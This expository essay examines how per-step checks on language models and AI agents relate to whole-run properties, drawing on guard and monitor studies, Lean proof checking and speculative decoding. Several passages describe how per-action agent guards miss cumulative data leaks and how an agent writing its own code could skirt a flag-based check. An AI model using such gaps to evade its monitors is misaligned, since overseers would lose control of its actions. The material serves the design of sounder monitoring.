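# Per-token guarantees and trajectory-level properties in autoregressive generation

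## What a check on each step can and cannot promise

A large language model generates text autoregressively, which means it produces one token at a time and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a database or an email account, works similarly on a larger scale. It takes an action, receives a result, and then takes the next action. These steps are a natural place for safeguards. A filter can rule out a token before it joins the text, and a permission system can refuse an action before it runs.

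The people who install these safeguards mostly care about the trajectory, which is the whole text or the agent's full run of actions and observations. They want to know whether the finished program compiles, or whether an agent leaked a customer's data at any point during its run. A per-step guarantee holds at each single step, and it is called a per-token guarantee when the step is a token. Such guarantees sometimes compose, meaning that together they imply the property of the trajectory, but often they do not. Whether they compose depends largely on the kind of property and on how much of the history the check can use.

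### From next tokens to whole texts

Write a text as $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The part that exists at a given step is the prefix. At step $t$ the model takes the prefix $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the next-token distribution. A simple piece of software, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the cycle starts again. The probability of the whole text then follows from the chain rule:

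$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the first token has probability 0.5, the second has 0.4 given the first, and the third has 0.9 given the first two, the three-token text has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. This calculation does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each factor takes the earlier tokens into account. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) explains that iterating any next-token model yields a distribution over whole sequences, and that every distribution over sequences of a fixed length comes from some next-token model. Generating one token at a time therefore does not in itself rule out any such distribution, but it is difficult to infer properties of the whole distribution from the individual next-token probabilities.

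For an agent, actions $a_t$ alternate with observations $o_t$. If $h_t$ stands for everything that happened before step $t$, the probability of a run is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,q(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

where the model supplies $\pi$ and the outside world supplies $q$. A safeguard on the agent can change $\pi$ only. It also has to work with incomplete information, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out: a check that runs before an action cannot use the action's result, which does not exist yet. They treat a run as a path of steps, each with a type, an input and an observed output, and report paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

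### Four kinds of property

The standard vocabulary comes from the theory of concurrent programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such runs. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that violates it has a finite prefix $\sigma_i$ that no continuation $\beta$ can repair:

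$$\sigma\not\models P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta:\;\sigma_i\beta\not\models P$$

An office agent might be forbidden to send email outside the company after reading the customer database. The agent violates this rule the moment it sends such an email, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. Checking the email step alone would not reveal the violation, since sending email is part of the agent's job, but checking the whole prefix would, because it includes the earlier database read. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses an older version of the same rule, that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Other safety properties, such as a ban on a particular token, can be checked one step at a time.

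Liveness is the requirement that some good thing eventually happens. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, every finite prefix $\alpha$ must have some continuation that satisfies the property:

$$\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\;\alpha\beta\models P$$

"Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. No single step or prefix can show a violation, because the answer might still come. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, examine this request-and-acknowledgement pattern and find that no finite prefix confirms or refutes it, so a program watching the run never reaches a definite verdict. Real agents are a little easier to check because their runs end, and a missing answer is then obvious, though it is too late to act on it. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. "An answer within fifty steps" is violated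 once fifty steps pass without an answer, and nothing later in the run can change that.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and everyday instructions tend to divide into the same two parts. "Pay the refund, but only after checking the customer's identity" contains a safety part (no payment before the check) and a liveness part (the payment happens). A guard may uphold the safety part perfectly even if the refund is never paid.

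A cumulative property says that a total stays under a limit, such as the 1,000 dollars an agent may spend or the amount of someone's calendar it may reveal. Strictly, this is also a safety property, since the step that pushes the total over the limit is the irreparable event. It deserves separate treatment because each step can look harmless on its own. A check can detect the violation from the prefix, but only if it keeps a running total. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi et al., 2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that moves several discharges earlier. Each change is justified, but together they break a rule about total observation time.

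Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this on a live agent in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, and ran it 60 times under each of three conditions. With no guard, the agent broke the limit in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose of the task, it broke the limit in 20, a difference well within chance. With a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure and refused any action once the total passed the limit, it never broke the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never broke the limit in any condition, so the rate of 22 in 60 is specific to one model on one synthetic task. The purpose guard's failure is the more general finding, because no single action conflicted with the declared purpose.

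Distributional properties concern how often outputs appear across many runs. Suppose a teacher uses a language model to write multiple-choice questions and wants the correct answer to land on A, B, C and D equally often. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that Google's Gemini models put it at C far too often. Any one question whose answer is C is fine, so checking a single step, a prefix or even a complete trajectory cannot reveal the violation. Clarkson and Schneider call such a property of sets of runs a hyperproperty, and their example is a bound on mean response time over all of a system's executions.

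Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, instructed models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls, and every model in the study behaved roughly like a switch that flips at 50%. Raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution, made essentially no difference. The sampler correctly draws tokens with the probabilities it receives, but those probabilities are wrong for the task. When Gu and colleagues prompted OLMo3-7B-Think for a uniformly random digit, its next-token distribution put about 69% on the digit 3, compared with 13% before the model's later training. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the same gap for biased coins, where models state the right probability when asked but then fail to sample from it.

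This can matter outside quizzes. In another test by Gu and colleagues, a model had to pick one of four servers to inspect and was told to choose each equally often. An attacker who hits one server succeeds 75% of the time if inspections are uniform. An attacker who had learned the pattern in the models' choices would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models.

Some rules can be checked by comparing just two runs, but not by looking at one. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share which slots are free but may not let the reasons for busy slots influence its offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, that slot is a confidential interview, the free slots are the same, and the assistant offers slot 11. The pair breaks the rule, though each run alone complies with it. The researchers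 prove that a monitor that watches one run and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm at all, because a single run compared with itself always complies. They also tested nine language models as judges on this example, thirty times each. Judging step by step, eight never blocked it and the ninth blocked it three times. When shown both runs, eight flagged it every time and one, Llama-4-Maverick, flagged it seventeen times.

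### How much history a check can use

Much deployed software checks only the current step. Ordinary access control is the clearest example. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, a policy takes the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed action and some shared records, and returns the probability that the action is a violation. Access control typically uses only the identity and the type of action, so an agent with permission to read the database and to send email can leak data. *PASTABench* (2026) similarly criticizes guard models, the language models that vet an agent's decisions, because most of them process each decision independently, which makes it hard to detect a risk that builds up from individually harmless actions.

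A check with access to the whole prefix can in principle detect every violation of a safety property, including violations of cumulative limits. The check rarely needs the full record, even in a run of several thousand steps. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a small running state, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched and whether a human has given approval, and updating it after each step. For the policies they list, this state is as informative as the full path. The calendar limit needs one number, and the database rule needs one bit. A check that works may therefore take only slightly more engineering than one that fails, provided somebody has noticed which number or bit to keep.

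Detecting a violation is different from preventing it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) restates the classical result that a monitor whose only power is to halt a run can enforce all safety properties and no others.

### Small chances over many steps

So far each check has given a firm yes or no. Many per-step guarantees are weaker and say only that a step breaks the rule with probability at most $e$. The union bound carries such a guarantee over to the trajectory. Let $A_t$ be the event that step $t$ breaks the rule. Then

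$$P(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(A_t)\;\le\;Te$$

The first inequality holds however the steps depend on one another, because the sum counts every run with a violation at least once. With $e = 0.0001$ and $T = 2{,}000$, the chance that a run contains a violation is at most 20%. If the steps were independent, the chance would be $1-(1-e)^T$, or about 18%.

Dependence between steps can put the true figure far below the bound. If violations never occur twice in the same run, the chance of a violation in a run can reach the full 20%. If instead one run in 10,000 breaks the rule at every step and the others never do, only 0.01% of runs contain a violation. The per-step rate is 0.0001 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

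The bound also reaches 100% at only 10,000 steps, where it is uninformative. Keeping it below 1% for a 2,000-step run would require a per-step rate below one in 200,000. It also applies only to rules that a run cannot break without breaking them at some step. In the calendar experiment, every action passed its local check, so $e$ and $Te$ were both zero for the local rule in those runs, but the agent still exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs.

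### Looking ahead from a prefix

A prefix may be free of violations and still be headed for one. The look-ahead probability measures this: it is the probability, given the prefix, that the finished trajectory will have the wanted property. Call the property $\alpha$. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, write it as a sum over all possible continuations. For a property that is simply true or false of the finished text, the sum becomes

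$$p(\alpha\mid y_{1:t})=\sum_{y_{t+1:T}}p(y_{t+1:T}\mid y_{1:t})\;\mathbf{1}[\,y_{1:T}\text{ has }\alpha\,]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the finished text has the property and 0 if not. Once a safety property is broken, the look-ahead probability is zero for good. For a liveness property a good continuation always exists on paper, though the model may give it almost no probability.

*Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (2026) gives a small example in which a toy model predicts each number from the two before it. Starting from the prefix 0, 1, the model must generate two more numbers, the last of which must be 4. The next number is 2 with probability 10/21 or 3 with probability 11/21. A 4 can follow either choice, so a check that tests only whether the goal is still reachable accepts both. But in the training data, the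 pair 1, 2 is always followed by 4, while the pair 1, 3 is followed by 4 in only one of eleven cases, so the look-ahead probability of ending in 4 is 1 after choosing 2 and 1/11 after choosing 3.

To generate texts that have the property, with the relative probabilities the model itself gives them, one applies Bayes' rule at each step:

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\alpha)\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;p(\alpha\mid y_{<t},y_t)$$

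In the toy example this raises the probability of choosing 2 from 48% to 91%. A stepwise filter with exact look-ahead probabilities would thus get the whole distribution right, and in this sense a per-step method can fully guarantee a trajectory-level property. But the sum is hard to compute, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ ways to continue a text by twenty tokens. In practice people estimate it by sampling continuations, training a predictor, or replacing the language model with a simpler one for which the sum is easy. Looking fewer steps ahead also helps. The agent monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) estimates at each step the chance of a violation within the next three steps, and intervening based on those estimates reduced violations across the models and environments in the study.

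### Invariants

Checks on single steps can guarantee a property of a whole run, without looking ahead, if they maintain an inductive invariant. This is a statement about the current state that is true at the start, is preserved by every allowed step, and implies the goal. By induction, the goal then holds after every step. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on this kind of argument. The guarantee does not weaken as the number of steps $T$ grows.

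For the spending limit, the invariant is "the total so far is at most 1,000 dollars", and the matching rule allows a payment only if the new total stays within the limit. A rule that only caps each payment at 200 dollars fails, because a permitted payment can take the total from 900 to 1,100.

The last condition, strength, can require proving more than the goal itself. In the database example, suppose the guard raises a flag when the agent reads the database and allows external email only while the flag is down. The goal is that no external email has followed a read. That statement alone is not inductive, because if a read had happened with the flag still down, the goal would hold only until the next permitted email. The proof needs the stronger statement that the goal holds and that the flag is up whenever a read has occurred. Every allowed step preserves this stronger statement. The guarantee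 therefore depends on the flag being right, and an agent that can write its own code might reach the database by a route that never raises it.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) takes this approach to guarding tool-using agents. It treats the task as controlling state changes. A separate program, written in the programming language and theorem prover Lean 4, allows a proposed action only if a formal policy permits it.

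Preserving invariants does not guarantee liveness, the property that something required eventually happens. An agent that does nothing preserves every invariant that was true at the start. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a policy engine that blocks all tasks reduces both the expected violations and the value of the work to zero.

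## Proof checkers and speculative decoding: when checking every step is enough

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, and its guarantee rests on an invariant of the kind just described. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition, from about a century ago, of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". If the axioms are true, then by induction every line is true, including the last one, which is the theorem, because B is true whenever A and "A implies B" are. The checker only compares each line with the earlier lines it depends on.

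### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the prover behind the LEANGUARD system, a theorem's statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the expression has that type. People and AI systems can build the expression any way they like, often with tactics, which are programs that construct parts of a proof. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, since the kernel checks whatever they produce. For the same reason, a proof can come from an untrusted source.

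Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the invariant in terms of set theory. Each expression $e$ stands for a set $[e]$. Whenever the kernel concludes that $e$ has type $t$, $[e]$ must be a member of $[t]$, and whenever it simplifies $e$ to $e'$, $[e]$ must equal $[e']$. A false statement stands for the empty set, which has no members, so the kernel cannot accept any expression as its proof. Like the flag in the database example, this invariant covers more than the goal, since it constrains every intermediate expression. *Proof-irrelevant model of CC with predicative induction and judgmental equality* (2011) carries out such an induction in full for a type theory related to Lean's.

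The argument depends on assumptions about set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) restates the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals (a type of very large infinite set).

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how primes are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

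Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes one of the checks. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Then nanoda, a second, independently written kernel, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems rely on and found no errors. If a checker let through a false lemma once in a million times, the union bound over that many lemmas would exceed 100% and give no guarantee. The induction works because a correct kernel never lets a false lemma through.

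People were slower to understand the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements, and this version also passed.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

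The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a statement has a valid proof from what the statement means. Lean can settle only the first. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a, b, c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the condition on $n$ impossible to meet would be worse, because the statement would then be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

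A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

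The question was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to assess. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial definitions carefully.

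### When one of the checks is wrong

The induction also assumes that the kernel applies every rule correctly. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to one missing check. In certain unusual type definitions, some arguments disappeared before the kernel had checked their types. A malicious program could use this gap to prove a false statement "or any other theorem", according to the *Lean 4.32.2* release note (Lean Language Reference, 2026). This one incomplete rule voided the guarantee for anyone who had to guard against malicious proofs. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

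The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug. Lawrence Paulson, in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), took this as a sign that storing proofs for outside checkers is mostly a useless burden, and knew of no case where such a checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI system specialized in cybersecurity had helped find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. I count that as evidence against Paulson's conclusion, though the Collatz case shows that two checkers can fail together.

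Lean's developers have since applied the same kind of induction to the checker. In October 2026 they released con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof. The result still depends on the consistency of set theory, the correctness of the compiler and runtime, and the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof.

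### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding guarantees something about probabilities rather than truth. A large language model normally runs once per token, and the runs cannot overlap because each needs the token before it. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) speeds this up by adding a much smaller model. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model, called the target, then computes its next-token distributions for all the drafted positions in a single run. A random rule determines which drafted tokens to keep.

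Let $p$ be the target's next-token distribution after some prefix and $q$ the small model's. The sampler keeps a drafted token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the positive part of $p-q$, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$p'(x)=\frac{\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_z \max(0,\,p(z)-q(z))}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, with $p=(0.7, 0.3)$ and $q=(0.4, 0.6)$. The small model drafts A 40% of the time, and the sampler always keeps it because 0.7/0.4 is more than 1. The small model drafts B 60% of the time, and the sampler keeps it with probability 0.3/0.6, or one half. So B comes out 30% of the time, and the sampler rejects the draft the other 30% of the time. Since $p-q$ is positive only for A, every replacement is A. A therefore comes out with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, which is exactly $p$.

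The same cancellation works for any vocabulary. A token $x$ is emitted as an accepted draft with probability $\min(p(x),q(x))$. The overall rejection probability equals the denominator of $p'$, so $x$ is emitted as a replacement with probability $\max(0,p(x)-q(x))$. These two probabilities add up to $p(x)$.

After the first rejection, the sampler discards the remaining draft tokens, because the small model based them on a token that is no longer in the text. Each token that stays therefore has the target model's distribution given the actual prefix. By the chain rule, every whole text then has the same probability as under the target model alone, so the rule for drawing single tokens is enough to guarantee the distribution over whole texts.

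A poor draft model makes speculative decoding slower but does not change the distribution of its output. Leviathan and colleagues used a model with 77 million parameters to draft for one with 11 billion, and translation ran 2.6 times faster with ordinary sampling. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the output as exact however far the draft model diverges from the target. But this guarantees only that the output matches the target model's. If the target produces answer C too often, the faster system will too, and if a grammar restricts the target's tokens, the output will reproduce any distortion the restriction causes.

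### Nearly exact steps

Just as the proof checker needed an invariant strong enough to imply the goal, speculative decoding needs exactness after every prefix. Deployed systems often fall slightly short of that exactness. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes, including lower-precision weights, how a server groups requests, and "lossy" versions of speculative decoding that trade accuracy for speed.

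They measure the resulting error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. For the two-token example it is 0.3. If a system's next-token distribution is within distance $d$ of the target's after every prefix, then its distribution over texts of $T$ tokens is within

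$$1-(1-d)^T$$

The proof generates one text from each model, using shared randomness so that the texts agree as often as possible. While the texts are identical, both models have the same prefix, so their next tokens agree with probability at least $1-d$. All $T$ tokens therefore agree with probability at least $(1-d)^T$. The total variation distance is at most the probability that the texts differ, so it is at most $1-(1-d)^T$. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) gives this proof for independent bits, and *SimpleMark* (2026) uses it for watermarked text under a similar independence assumption. Pairing the tokens prefix by prefix extends the proof to language models.

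With $d = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is 0.63, and some systems reach it. Suppose the target never produces a certain token, and the approximate system produces it with probability 0.001 at every step but is otherwise faithful. About 63% of the approximate system's 1,000-token texts will contain that token. To keep the bound below 0.01 at this length, $d$ would have to be about 0.00001.

Other systems with the same $d$ stay much closer to the target. If the target flips a fair coin 1,000 times and the approximate system's coin lands heads with probability 0.501, the distance between the two distributions over whole sequences is about 0.025. A bound in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) replaces the single figure $d$ with the sum of the per-token distances, averaged over texts from one of the two distributions. This helps when large errors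 occur only after rare prefixes, but for both of these examples the bound is 1, the largest value the distance can take.

One can also estimate the total variation distance between two systems' whole texts directly. Price and colleagues sample texts from one system, compute each text's probability under both, and average $\max(0,\,1-\mu(x)/\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ is the system that produced the text and $\mu$ is the other. By their formula, 600 texts are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 90% confidence, whatever the length of the texts. This requires exact next-token probabilities from both systems; when the reported probabilities are noisy, the work involved can grow with the square of the text's length. Engineers more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence because, unlike total variation, its value for a whole text is the sum of its expected per-token values, but it becomes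 infinite if one system can produce a token that the other never does.

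## The claim that small errors doom long outputs, tested on a running sum

The expression $(1-d)^T$, which bounds the chance that two nearly identical systems produce the same text, has a more famous use as an argument against autoregressive models in general. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it at a debate in March 2023 on a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". LeCun's post about the slides, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, defines $e$ as the probability that a generated token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

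$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. LeCun concludes that training can reduce $e$ but cannot solve the problem, and that a solution would have to give up autoregressive generation. He repeated this conclusion at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. Brown University (2026) reports that he still regards large language models as essentially a dead end.

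The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

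### How step accuracy turns into length

The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, then $p^H = s$, and taking logarithms gives

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, $p = 0.99$ gives a horizon of 69 steps and $p = 0.999$ gives 693. The second model would look barely better on a single-step test, yet it can complete tasks ten times as long. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. The horizon is much shorter if the user needs a higher success rate. At $p = 0.999$, it is only ten steps for a 99% chance of success.

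### The running sum

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

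The researchers ran models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best model, were still free of mistakes. A constant step accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, which is well below the model's first-turn accuracy.

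The accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so an early mistake carried forward cannot explain the decline. The models stayed close to perfect over long runs of lookups alone or additions alone, but they had trouble keeping a total while also looking things up.

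The decline had two plausible explanations. The growing length of the conversation might make each step harder, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, because after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

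Three larger models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) also finds a causal effect of past errors in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, by resuming matched runs from the same state with the same number of actions left. These results contradict the assumptions that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent. They suggest that long outputs are less reliable than LeCun's formula would predict from the first-step error rate.

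### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on "thinking" in the Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may push a model towards getting the task right rather than continuing the pattern. The thinking models also started each turn without access to their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

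Qwen3 reasoning models resist old wrong totals, but wrong draft solutions still reduce their accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it. On ten hard competition problems, a single wrong draft reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. Drops of 10 to 20 percentage points were typical across the study, and telling the models that the draft was wrong did not prevent them. One likely reason is that a draft, unlike a total, contains reasoning that the model can imitate.

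Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once to find the most words they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the constant-error formula, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But the order of the words does not matter in a sum, so a model could in theory add many of them in parallel.

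A newer test rules out that shortcut. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a message into a 128-bit number. This took 196 tool calls in a fixed order, and the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. Through one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%) were correct. With a constant 99% accuracy per call, about 14% would be correct. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, though the researchers aborted some of these during development.

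Nearly half of the unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 of the 196 calls, and seven of the long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. A constant error rate would have spread the failures evenly. The success rate also fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Removing old reasoning may have protected the models in the running-sum task, but here the model apparently relied on that reasoning as working memory.

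Current frontier models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models write code for working 3D worlds, finds that GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps is about a fifth of its score on short tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides computer tasks into segments and reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes a segment 88% of the time on average and all six segments 47% of the time. For GLM-5.3-Flash the figures are 74% and 16%. In both cases the overall rate is almost exactly the sixth power of the average because of how the average is calculated, so the fit is not evidence of a constant error rate. The average is the geometric mean of the pass rates among runs that reached each segment, and by the chain rule the product of those rates is the overall success rate, however unequal they are.

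### Cliffs and key tokens

If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, accuracy would decline smoothly with length. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks that repeat one simple operation: shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding long integers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The study used GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models, all without tools. All 19 curves of accuracy against length ruled out independent errors. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short strings, then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 symbols depending on the model and the task.

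Their main formula for the share of fully correct answers of length $N$ is

$$\exp\!\left(-\beta_0 N\alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a basic error rate and $\alpha$ determines how fast it grows with length. If $\alpha = 1$, this is the usual exponential decay. With $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.03$, accuracy is 81% at 50 steps and 15% at 100, compared with 65% at 100 steps if errors were independent. The study establishes that there is a cliff, but other formulas with a cliff fit the data about as well, so its exact shape is uncertain.

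Hou and colleagues also ran a sharper test by splitting the task. With independent errors, splitting cannot help, because two halves that each succeed with probability $(1-e)^{n/2}$ both succeed with probability $(1-e)^n$. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the quantum strings in two pieces, the length at which its accuracy fell to half rose from about 80 to 136, and with three pieces it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when combining correct pieces, which cancelled much of the benefit.

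Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also find that $(1-e)^n$ fits poorly, using 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that combines information from earlier tokens, accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. In a simple case of their theory, accuracy at length $c$ is $1-\exp(-1/(rc^2))$, where $r$ measures the noise. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. At greater lengths, it falls more slowly than an exponential, while Hou and colleagues' formula falls faster, but accuracy is by then so low that the difference hardly matters in practice.

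Other researchers question whether every token carries the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, account for most of the risk. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, the probability of a correct text is roughly

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Suppose a 1,000-token text has 90 of these key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are never wrong. The text is then correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

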